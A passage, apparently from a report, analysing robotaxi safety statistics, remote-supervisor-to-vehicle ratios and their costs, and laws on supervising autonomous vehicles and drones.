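The latest figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. That reduction is too large to be due to chance. But with so few crashes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, so the rise from 90% to 95% is weak evidence that the cars improved.

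Milder crashes are more common, so their rates can be estimated more reliably. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, and 0.29 crashes in which an airbag went off, compared with 1.61. Both rates are 82% lower. At junctions, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 48%.

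Waymo builds the human benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total mileage from the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, the mileage of both is in the human total, but when a Waymo car hits somebody else's, only the Waymo car's mileage is in Waymo's. An average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make people look almost twice as safe as they are.
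3. It raises the human figure for crashes with any injury, because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of these to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbags.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, since the 32% is a national estimate. Without this step, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. The fourth step addresses how much danger varies by place. The benchmark for serious injuries is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

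An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

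The IIHS could make this comparison only for Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Waymo's record does not show that a competitor's cars are safe.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Neither comparison covers freeways, which account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The cities where Waymo operates also get little snow, and its benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, even though people crash more often late at night.

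Injury figures make driverless cars look like safer drivers than they are, because many of the cars that crash are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about 52% of driverless crashes in US federal data involved an empty car. In the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure rose to 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the difference in injury rates. A company could therefore lower its injury rate by driving more empty miles, even if its cars drove no more safely.

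Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags go off whether or not the car is occupied. The reduction in airbag deployments is 82%, the same as for injuries, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the benefit.

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars with poor brakes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than drivers in general. Against the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so modern equipment accounts for little of the difference. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

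### What the mileage shows about deaths

At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died in crashes if humans had driven Waymo's 271 million miles. This comparison is loose because that rate includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths alone, and reports them together with serious injuries.

Waymo's total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in one of the others. Waymo's car did nothing wrong, but this death still counts because the human rate also includes deaths that the driver could not have prevented. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to nearly 580 million.

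Even a low death count over 271 million miles would be weak evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of causing no more than one death over that distance.

Deciding which crashes to count is also difficult. In August 2026, a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo vehicle in the opposite lane and died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's method includes every crash in which a person or object touches a moving Waymo car, regardless of fault. This is the fairest rule because human records include such cases. But when the expected number is three, a single crash of this kind can change the result.

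Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results and the fall in serious injuries support the idea that the cars prevent deaths, but neither rules out a rare, severe failure that has not happened yet. Human drivers fail one at a time, but a defective update could affect a whole fleet and cause several deaths in a day.

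### The dispute over "safer than a human on average"

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that causing less harm per mile than human drivers is necessary but not sufficient for deploying a driverless fleet. They add five conditions. The cars should not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and they should almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person. Their makers should follow the industry's own safety standards, deal with each dangerous behaviour separately and treat the public fairly.

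One hypothetical fleet halves road deaths, but everyone it kills is a child getting on or off a school bus. Few people would accept that. In another, the whole benefit comes from automatic emergency braking, which any new car could have, and the driving software improves nothing.

Their objection to negligence draws on how courts treat people. A driver who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian can't offer decades of careful driving as a defence. Somebody who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". US regulators take a similar approach, ordering or negotiating recalls for particular defects regardless of the average safety record. Waymo had to recall its cars over problems with school buses and construction zones even though its overall record was excellent.

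On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars have not shifted risk onto the groups it measures. Injury crashes are down 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. Koopman and Widen also worry that cautious robotaxis will brake unexpectedly and get hit from behind, but the IIHS found that this happened to Waymo's cars 40% less often than to human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo has done less well on the condition about negligence. Its cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which breaks a basic traffic rule even if they have not injured a child.

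The opposing argument is that waiting leads to more deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the effect of releasing self-driving cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, and found that this generally saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones. Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of US state road-safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless but tolerates the deaths human drivers cause.

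Waymo estimates that its fleet, which drives over 4 million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, taking all its cars off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes, assuming people drove the same trips instead. Anyone who wants to stop the whole fleet over school buses has to weigh those injuries against the ones a pause would prevent.

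The argument that delay leads to more deaths is strong for keeping a fleet that has already shown a large safety benefit. It is much weaker for a new company, because nobody can know whether its cars are safer than human drivers until they have driven millions of miles. The 2018 death in Tempe happened in a test programme whose cars had driven far too little to show any benefit.

The two sides also disagree less about a fleet like Waymo's than they seem to. A company can keep its cars running and still be obliged to fix a dangerous pattern quickly, or to avoid certain streets while it does. It would lose a few trips but keep most of the benefit. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Koopman wants companies to reach an acceptable standard first and only then optimise for safety or profit. One practical reason to agree is that a shocking crash can set the technology back further than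 a cautious launch would. Cruise's service, for example, never recovered after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023.

How large the average benefit should be is a matter of judgement. A survey that Koopman and Widen cite found that people would tolerate cars four to five times as safe as human drivers but would be broadly comfortable only with cars a hundred times as safe. Waymo has reduced injuries by a factor of between five and six, and serious injuries by a factor of about 20.

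### Safety cases

Because mileage comes too late, a company has to justify removing the person with other evidence. A safety case sets out that evidence as an argument. It begins with a claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe without a driver on these streets in dry weather", and divides it into smaller claims that engineers can test. A simplified example might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
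|---|---|---|
| The car handles normal traffic | Simulation and supervised driving | The safety driver corrected errors that nobody logged |
| It recognises when it has left its operating domain | Track tests with floods, smoke and roadworks | Conditions that nobody thought to test |
| It can stop safely after a fault | Engineers disconnect sensors and brakes on purpose | The only place to stop is a fast lane |
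| Remote staff answer correctly and in time | Audits and emergency drills | A blackout makes every car ask at once |

The last column matters most because a safety case that contains only favourable evidence can make a weak system look sound. A good reviewer therefore looks for what would make each claim false.

Waymo says it breaks down possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria for each and checks that they are met before releasing a version of its software. It then uses the crash record to test whether that process works. This is a sensible use of both kinds of evidence, but the company sets the criteria itself, so outsiders would need to see them as well as the results to judge whether they are strict enough.

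Waymo's aim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a common phrase in car safety. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, objects that in practice the phrase means a car is not dangerous enough to recall, and compares this to calling food edible because it isn't poisonous. He also asks who will notice, when nobody is driving, that someone is abusing the vehicle or that it has left the conditions it was designed for. A human driver notices both without being told to, so a safety case for a driverless car has to assign each job to the software, the passengers or the remote staff.

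Independent tests can expose a bad system before it reaches the public. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only six of the 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average driver. A pass would have been less informative, because a system can do well on 14 known skills and still fail in a situation the testers left out.

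### Removing the person in stages

A company can limit the damage from a mistaken safety case by removing human supervisors first where errors do the least harm. It can start at low speeds, since a car at 40 mph carries four times the energy of one at 20 mph and takes much longer to stop. It can also limit where the cars drive. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public one city at a time, according to the IIHS, starting with Phoenix in 2020, followed by San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. The company added freeways later.

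Each stage produces evidence for the next, starting with evidence about milder outcomes. The table uses the rule of three with Waymo's human benchmarks and, for deaths, the 2013 national rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag goes off | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
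| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles when the company told investors in July 2026 that there had been no notable incidents. Even if nobody had been hurt over those miles, the rule of three would show only that the injury rate was below about eight per million miles, which is more than twice the human benchmark. By October the cars had driven nearly 2 million miles. With no injuries, that would be enough to show a lower injury rate than human drivers have, but not a lower rate of serious injuries. These comparisons are rough because the benchmark comes from Waymo's cities.

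The early stages therefore prove very little by themselves, but they are worthwhile because they put few people at risk. If a car were ten times as dangerous as a human driver, a pilot of 100,000 miles would have about a one in five chance of causing a serious injury, while a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would cause about eight a week.

Some of the evidence also stops applying when the system moves to a new stage. Fourteen million clean miles on city streets provide little evidence about safety on freeways, where crashes are rarer per mile but happen at higher speeds. The company could put safety drivers back in for the new roads, but it should account for the fact that they watch least well when the car already seems good. Whether regulators allow each step is a separate question from whether the evidence supports it.

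### Why a software update weakens earlier evidence

Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions of its software. The company pools the miles from all versions because smaller samples would give less certain results, and because researchers do the same when they study features such as automatic braking. It also points out that recent miles make up most of the total, since the fleet has grown quickly.

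Pooling is a fair way to measure the service's effect on road safety so far, but it is less useful for deciding whether next week's version is safe. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that a fleet with a lower rate of harm may lose that advantage if an update introduces a major problem. Strictly, a new version starts with no miles. In six weeks of use, Waymo's fleet would drive about 24 million miles with it. That could be enough to compare serious injuries with the human benchmark, but it is less than a tenth of the distance needed to compare deaths.

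A bad update could also go unnoticed for some time. If it made serious-injury crashes ten times as frequent as in Waymo's record, the fleet would run for more than two weeks, on average, before the first one. That crash would raise the pooled total from about three to about four, and the published reduction would barely change. Waymo therefore has to watch for signs of trouble that occur more often than serious crashes, such as hard braking, minor contacts and broken traffic rules.

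How much of the old evidence still counts depends on what the engineers changed. A new screen for passengers leaves nearly all of it intact. A change to how the car predicts other road users, like the one in August 2025 that led to the school bus violations, can alter its behaviour almost anywhere. After an update like that, a company should repeat the relevant parts of the safety case and try the new version on a small number of cars. It could also put safety drivers back in those cars for the first few weeks, which would cost little for a company with thousands of cars, and the drivers would have a specific reason to stay alert.

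## How many devices each supervisor covers today

Few companies publish how many devices each supervisor covers, and those that do count different things. The best-documented figure comes from Waymo, which in February 2026 had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. That is more than other robotaxi companies have reported, but much of the difference comes from how Waymo counts its cars and from the size of its fleet.

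### Reported ratios

In November 2023, a few weeks after California suspended its driverless permits, Cruise told CNBC that it had one remote agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The New York Times had earlier reported one intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise said its cars started a remote session every four to five miles, often before it was clear whether they would need help.

The figure for Baidu's Apollo Go comes from Chinese press reports about its service in Wuhan and is the weakest evidence in the table. Pony.ai, another Chinese robotaxi company, gave its figure to investors.

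| Date | Service | Devices per supervisor | What the figure counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Kiwibot, pavement robots | Up to 3 | The most robots one remote worker could handle | San Francisco Chronicle |
| November 2023 | Cruise, robotaxis | 15–20 | Driverless cars per remote agent | The company, to CNBC |
| 2024 | Apollo Go, robotaxis | About 3 | Cars per remote operator in Wuhan | Chinese press |
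| 2025 | Pony.ai, robotaxis | About 20, with a target of 30 | Cars per remote assistant | The company, to investors |
| February 2026 | Waymo, robotaxis | About 43 | All cars in the fleet per agent on duty | The company, on its website and to Senator Markey |

The other six companies that Markey questioned gave no ratio. Aurora runs its driverless trucks day and night with remote staff in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, but it did not say in its letter how many people work there or how many trucks they cover. May Mobility wrote that it has "a relatively small number" of agents.

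Figures for delivery drones are hard to compare with these because companies usually quote the maximum number of aircraft a regulator allows one pilot to oversee, rather than how many people are on duty. Mines have used driverless haul trucks since 2008, on private roads where the operator controls who enters. A mine could have few controllers per truck because it has no pedestrians or cyclists, even if its software was much less capable than a robotaxi's. The controllers work alongside people who drive the loaders, graders and water carts.

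### What Waymo's figure counts

A fleet of 3,000 cars includes some that are charging, waiting for repair or parked at a depot. Waymo does not disclose how many vehicles are in service (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), but its mileage allows a rough estimate.

Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or 190 miles per car per day. If they averaged 15 mph, each car drove for just under 13 hours a day, and about 1,600 of the 3,000 cars were on the road at a typical moment. Each agent therefore covered about 23 moving cars, compared with 43 cars counting the whole fleet. The number of moving cars per agent would be 28 at an average speed of 12 mph and 17 at 20 mph.

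Mileage also gives a measure that doesn't depend on speed. Keeping seventy agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each hour of an agent's time covered about 340 miles of driving. A company could publish this figure without revealing how many cars it has in each city, and the figure would be harder to inflate by buying cars that sit in a depot.

The fleet has grown since February, reaching 4,000 cars by October 2026, and Waymo plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If Waymo still had 70 people on duty in October, each covered about 57 cars. If it had hired in proportion to the fleet, about 93 people were on duty and each still covered about 43. At that ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 people on duty at once.

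Waymo told Markey that it expects requests per mile to keep falling and its staffing to change accordingly. Its letter also lists "operator-to-vehicle ratios" as confidential, although it gives both numbers needed to calculate one. Waymo may have meant more detailed ratios, such as those for each task or time of day.

### How often the cars need help

How often cars request help would show whether a company covers more cars per person because the cars have improved. None of the seven companies would give that rate to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies", and May Mobility wrote that its rate is continually changing. Waymo clearly has the number, because it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. It argues that competitors could use the figure to learn about its engineering progress and growth plans.

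Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, but it gives neither a starting point nor a current value. The total work may not have fallen, because Waymo's cars are also driving more. They drove about 5.3 million miles in California in May 2025 and at least 9.7 million in May 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut, a site that compiles state filings. Requests per mile would have had to fall by 45% over that year to keep the number of requests level.

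California's filings come closer to giving a public rate than anything the companies told Markey. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), San Francisco's transport agencies thought a record of every call for remote assistance could be useful, while Cruise, Waymo and Zoox wanted to report only the cases in which someone had to go and retrieve a stopped car.

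The regulator chose something in between, which it calls a stoppage event. The car must have stopped and be unable to proceed without outside help, whether remote or in person. The stop must last at least 30 seconds to count in fleet totals, and at least two minutes to require its own record.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops with remote help over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles. These are probably stoppage events, though the count could use either time limit. Either way, it excludes requests that a car makes while moving and those that an agent answers within seconds.

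Cruise's figure for 2023 included every session, even those the car resolved by itself before anyone looked, while Waymo's probably includes only long stops. The 40- to 80-fold difference between the figures therefore overstates how much less Waymo's cars depend on help than Cruise's did.

The rate covers the only part of Waymo's need for help that outsiders can measure, and it was the same in the second and third quarters. Waymo's claim of improvement could still be true, because short requests may have become rarer even though long stops did not. Two quarters are also too few to show a trend, and conditions changed between them. Waymo kept its cars off freeways from May until the end of July, and the miles they drove without an assigned ride rose by 50% in the third quarter.

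In a filing to the regulator, Waymo objects to this measure because an agent may help a stopped car that would have moved off anyway, and it says only an expert review of each stop could settle whether the help was necessary. The count may therefore include stops where no help was needed.

Long stops also seem to take up little of remote agents' time. Waymo's cars drove 4 million miles each week in February, so at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles they would make about 117 stops an hour. To keep 70 people busy, each stop would have to occupy an agent for 36 minutes. Waymo says its agents usually finish in seconds, so they must spend most of their time on short requests, on other tasks such as checking whether a car is clean, or waiting for the next request.

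Zoox's filings show that its rate of stops per trip differs greatly between cars with and without a driver on board, so an average of the two groups would reveal little about either. For the second quarter of 2026, Platform Aeronaut lists 935 records of individual stops by Zoox's driverless cars and 50,433 trip records, or about two stops per 100 trips. For cars with a driver on board, it lists 671 stops and 771 trips, a rate nearly 50 times as high. Companies often use drivers to test new software or new areas, which may explain the difference.

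Much of the data is still not public. The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page shows that Waymo has claimed confidentiality for parts of every report on its paid service since spring 2022. In August 2026 the page still listed all of those claims as "currently under review". The page does not list WeRide, a Chinese company that tests robotaxis in California, among the companies claiming confidentiality, but the rules on stoppage events don't require any company to report how many remote staff it had on duty.

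Waymo can release such data when it chooses. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative declined on 9 January to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled in the San Francisco blackout. Three weeks later the company reported 1,593 stops, but said it could still claim confidentiality for similar data in future. The disclosure seems to have done Waymo little commercial harm, which weakens the argument that such numbers must stay secret. However, competitors can learn less from figures for one bad day than they could from regular reports.

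### Whether the ratios track reliability

Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent is more than twice Cruise's 15 to 20, but Waymo's cars do not necessarily need less than half as much help. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time. If 400 cars were on the road and each received help 3% of the time, an average of 12 agents would be busy. By the Erlang formula, Cruise would need 20 agents to have someone free for 99% of requests. That gives 20 cars per agent, at the top of the range it reported.

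The same calculation for 1,600 cars, roughly the number Waymo had on the road at once, gives about 61 agents, or 26 cars per agent. Waymo's agents covered about 23 each. A fleet that needed as much help as Cruise's did in 2023 could therefore have had a ratio like Waymo's simply by being larger.

Waymo's cars may still be better than Cruise's were. Waymo may keep more spare staff so that it can answer faster, and its 70 agents include the Event Response Team. The ratio alone doesn't show whether a fleet seldom needs help and has plenty of spare staff, or often needs help and has few.

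Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent is consistent with very different rates of requests for help. Suppose the agents were busy half the time. If each request took 30 seconds, each car would request help about once every six miles. If each took two minutes, it would be about once every 23 miles.

Pooling supervisors also raises the number of devices each one covers, and Waymo's agents serve all its cities from one pool. Rules can keep that number down. The reported figure of three cars per operator in Wuhan matches a limit in national guidance that China issued in December 2023, so it may reflect what Baidu was allowed to do rather than how much supervision its cars needed.

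Easier routes can also make a fleet look more capable. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars have been off freeways since November 2026, when California's regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard". If requests per mile fall over the following winter, it may be partly because the cars no longer encounter freeway roadworks. Expanding to new cities can make a fleet look less capable. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in new cities encountering situations for which they have no script. A company that enters several cities in a year could see its rate of requests stay flat even while its software improves everywhere it already operated.

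Cheap labour can keep the cost of supervision low even when each person covers few robots. At Kiwibot, where workers earned less than $2 an hour and supervised three robots each, supervision cost less than 67 cents per robot per hour. A company paying $40 an hour per supervisor would need 60 robots per person to match that. A business with very cheap supervisors therefore has little reason to raise its ratio. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and if Waymo had to hire all of them in the United States, it might try harder to reduce their number.

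None of these ratios measures harm. Cruise reported 15 to 20 cars per agent one month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### The people outside the ratio

Staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four employees, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40 of them. Aurora's remote specialists alternate between three and four 12-hour shifts a week, an average of 42 hours, so Aurora needs four people per desk before allowing for breaks, holidays or illness. Tesla's remote operators typically spend 7.5 hours of each shift actively working and may work at most five days in a row. If each operator works five shifts a week, Tesla would need about 4.5 people per desk.

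Waymo's typical shifts last nine hours and overlap by an hour. If each agent works five shifts a week, with an hour of breaks per shift, the company needs 4.2 agents per desk, or nearly 300 to keep 70 on duty. With another 10% or so for leave and training, it would employ about 325. That is roughly nine cars per agent on the payroll, compared with 43 per agent on duty. The on-duty ratio is the right one for judging whether somebody will answer a request, but the payroll ratio is better for estimating costs or jobs.

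Waymo's service also depends on many people who are not among the 70 agents. Its letter mentions mechanics, electricians, security staff, depot managers, people who prepare cars for passengers, and professional drivers who test the technology. The company told California's regulator that its Rider Support team contacts passengers when a trip is interrupted. It also has incident managers on duty at all hours and more than 100 specialists on call for the most serious events. Waymo presents these people as evidence of the jobs it creates, and says the number of remote agents "pales in comparison" with its local workforce. That is probably true, but it also means that the ratio of 43 cars per agent greatly understates how many people the service needs.

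Cruise has public figures for both groups. The New York Times reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers for each of its 400 cars, or about 600 people. Cruise's own ratio implies that only 20 to 27 remote agents were on duty at once. Both figures can be correct, but they give very different impressions of how much human work the cars required.

Some of this work grows with the number of cars, and better driving software would not reduce it. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a worker at a Waymo depot who has found human faeces on the back seat. A human taxi driver would normally clean up such a mess or stop the passenger before it happened. If cleaning took ten minutes per car per day, a fleet of 3,000 would need 500 hours of cleaning a day, or about 21 people working at any given moment.

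Field crews are somewhere in between, because better software reduces the number of stranded cars but a growing fleet increases it. If 1% of the stops that Hubbard reports needed somebody to visit the car, crews in California would make about 18 visits a day. Each visit might take an hour or more with travel, so it could use as much labour as dozens of remote answers. The amount of map drawing and training data labelling depends more on how many cities a company enters and how often it changes its software than on how many cars it has, so the cost of this work per mile falls as the fleet grows, even if nobody works faster.

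### Where a higher ratio stops saving money

The cost of remote supervision per mile is:

cost per mile = hourly cost of one supervisor ÷ (cars per supervisor × average speed)

The table is based on a supervisor cost of $40 an hour, including overheads, and an average car speed of 15 mph. It includes only cars that are driving. The last column uses Hubbard's figures for Waymo in California, where the average ride was 4.25 miles and 47.9% of all miles were driven without a rider. The cost per ride therefore includes about eight miles of supervision.

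| Cars per supervisor | Supervision cost per mile | Supervision cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.67 | $21.75 |
| 3 | 89 cents | $7.25 |
| 40 | 6.7 cents | 54 cents |
| 200 | 1.3 cents | 11 cents |

Going from three cars per person to 40 saves 82 cents a mile, which may decide whether the business can survive. Going from 40 to 200 saves only about five cents more. For a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the first step saves about $171 million a year and the second about $11 million. Going from 200 to 400 would save another $1.4 million a year.

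Vogt made a similar point about Cruise in 2023, arguing that remote assistance already took so little of the cars' time that reducing it much further would not save much. He had an interest in playing down remote assistance, since the press was reporting that people were secretly running his cars, but the arithmetic supports him. At one agent for every 15 to 20 cars, remote assistance would have cost Cruise about 13 to 18 cents a mile on the assumptions above. The company's 1.5 operations workers per car would have cost far more.

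At $40 an hour each, Waymo's agents would have cost about 12 cents a mile in February, because each hour of an agent's work covered 340 miles. If the half in the Philippines cost $10 an hour instead, the average would fall to about 7 cents. To save as much with only American staff, Waymo would need each agent to cover 60% more miles. Moving jobs abroad is much quicker than improving the software by that much, which may be why Waymo did it before its competitors.

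The faster a device travels, the fewer each person has to supervise before further gains stop mattering. A truck averaging 60 mph covers four times as many miles an hour as the robotaxi in the table, so supervision costs the same per mile with ten trucks per person as with 40 robotaxis. One person would have to supervise 150 pavement robots travelling at 4 mph to match that cost, although their trips are so short that the cost per delivery matters more. If a delivery occupies the robot for half an hour, supervision adds $6.67 at three robots per person, 50 cents at 40 and 10 cents at 200.

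Beyond about 40 cars per person, other costs become more important. Ten minutes of cleaning a day at $30 an hour costs 2.6 cents a mile for a car that drives 190 miles a day, which is twice the cost of supervision at 200 cars per person. Empty driving matters even more, because it adds electricity, tyre wear, depreciation and supervision to the cost of every ride.

Very high ratios of devices to supervisors also leave few people to handle emergencies. With 1,600 cars on the road, raising the ratio from 200 to 400 cars per person would reduce the number of people on duty from eight to four.

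## What the law requires of supervisors

Laws on supervision can set how many devices one person supervises, what qualifications that person needs, or what result the company must achieve. A fixed number stops a company from assigning more devices to each supervisor, however reliable the devices become. A rule about qualifications does not limit the number of devices. A rule about results lets the company choose both the number and the qualifications, but it works only if a regulator can check the result.

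### Fixed numbers

China has the best-known staff-to-car ratio for robotaxis. National guidance from December 2023 lets fully driverless taxis rely on remote safety staff if the city agrees and there is at least one staff member for every three cars. Chinese authorities have reportedly loosened this requirement since. Pony.ai's 2025 figure of about 20 cars per assistant would have exceeded the three-car limit, unless its assistants did a different job from the safety staff in the guidance.

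California nearly adopted the Chinese ratio. State senator Dave Cortese's bill on driverless vehicles, SB 1246, originally required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger vehicles "at all times", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Another version, summarised by the California Legislature, set the ratio at one to five. By June 2026 the ratio had been removed, and the bill instead required companies to have enough staff to answer every call immediately (California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026).

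Under Part 107, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small commercial drones, a pilot needs a waiver to fly more than one at a time. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. A company would appoint an operations supervisor, who answers for the operation, and flight coordinators, who oversee the flights and step in if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence. A delivery company could have up to 100 drones in use with the simpler of two kinds of approval, but would need the more demanding kind for a larger fleet.

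The limit of 100 drones applies to the whole fleet rather than to each person. Unlike a ratio of drones to people, it limits how many drones a single bad update or network failure can affect.

### Arguments for and against a ratio

The main argument for requiring a ratio of supervisors to vehicles is that an inspector can check it by counting desks and vehicles. Checking whether a company has enough staff for its workload takes data on help requests, which companies keep secret. A ratio also forces a company to keep spare staff for a crisis, even if they have little to do on an ordinary day.

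The table applies several ratios to the fleet of 3,000 devices used earlier to illustrate Erlang's formula. Each request takes a minute, and the first row shows how many staff are needed for someone to be free for 99% of requests.

| Staffing rule | Supervisors | Time busy at one request an hour | Time busy at one request every ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for 99% of requests | 64, then 11 | 78% | 45% |
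| One per 20 devices | 150 | 33% | 3% |
| One per five devices | 600 | 8% | 0.8% |
| One per three devices | 1,000 | 5% | 0.5% |

If a blackout made every device request help again ten minutes after its last answer, the fleet would need about 270 people. The two strictest ratios would provide far more than that, but one person per 20 devices would be too few. So a strict ratio would probably have prevented the long waits for remote advice in San Francisco, though not the stoppage in Wuhan.

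Requiring one supervisor for every three devices would leave many people idle. Each supervisor would be busy for three minutes an hour, and for 18 seconds an hour once requests became ten times rarer. The company would save nothing on supervisors by improving its devices, so it would look for savings elsewhere, perhaps by hiring the cheapest staff it could find or giving them a second job at the same desk. It would still comply, because the rule requires a certain number of supervisors but doesn't require them to be ready to answer.

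The number of people a staffing rule requires also depends on whether it counts the whole fleet or only the cars on the road. In February 2026, when Waymo had 70 people on duty, a rule requiring one person for every three cars would have required 1,000 if it covered the whole fleet and about 530 if it covered only cars on the road.

*California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, lists the one-to-three ratio among the bill's "arbitrary and prescriptive mandates". It also criticizes the bill for treating remote drivers and remote assistants alike. The second objection is stronger because no single ratio suits both jobs. A remote driver who is steering a car can't safely do anything else, while an assistant who answers a question every 20 minutes can cover many cars.

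California's legislators were probably right to drop the ratio, but they also gave up its protection against surges in requests for help. A company could provide that protection more cheaply by showing, in a drill, that it can handle every car in a city needing help at once. It might use reserve staff, or cars that park themselves when nobody answers.

### Why airliners still have two pilots

Large airliners must have two pilots, and European regulators recently considered relaxing that rule. Airbus and Dassault had been working on aircraft that one pilot could fly during the cruise while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of the idea from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show such flights to be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls.

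Most of the missing evidence was about the pilots. With one pilot at the controls, the aircraft would have to detect if that pilot fell ill or fell asleep. The other pilot would have to be fit to act soon after waking, when people think slowly. Some part of the cockpit would also have to catch the mistakes that two pilots now catch by checking each other. Toilet breaks were also a problem.

A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours. To meet aviation's usual limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the arrangements for detecting this and waking the other pilot could fail no more than once in a thousand times. Showing that would take 3,000 successful trials in a row, by the rule of three, with pilots who were really asleep.

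The two-pilot rule sets a fixed number, but a manufacturer can change it by producing evidence. EASA did not have to prove that flying with one pilot at the controls was dangerous. Regulators could do the same for robotaxis, starting with a strict ratio of supervisors to cars and relaxing it for each company that shows it can manage with fewer people. The standard of proof could be lower than in aviation because a car, unlike an airliner in flight, can usually stop.

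### Roles and qualifications

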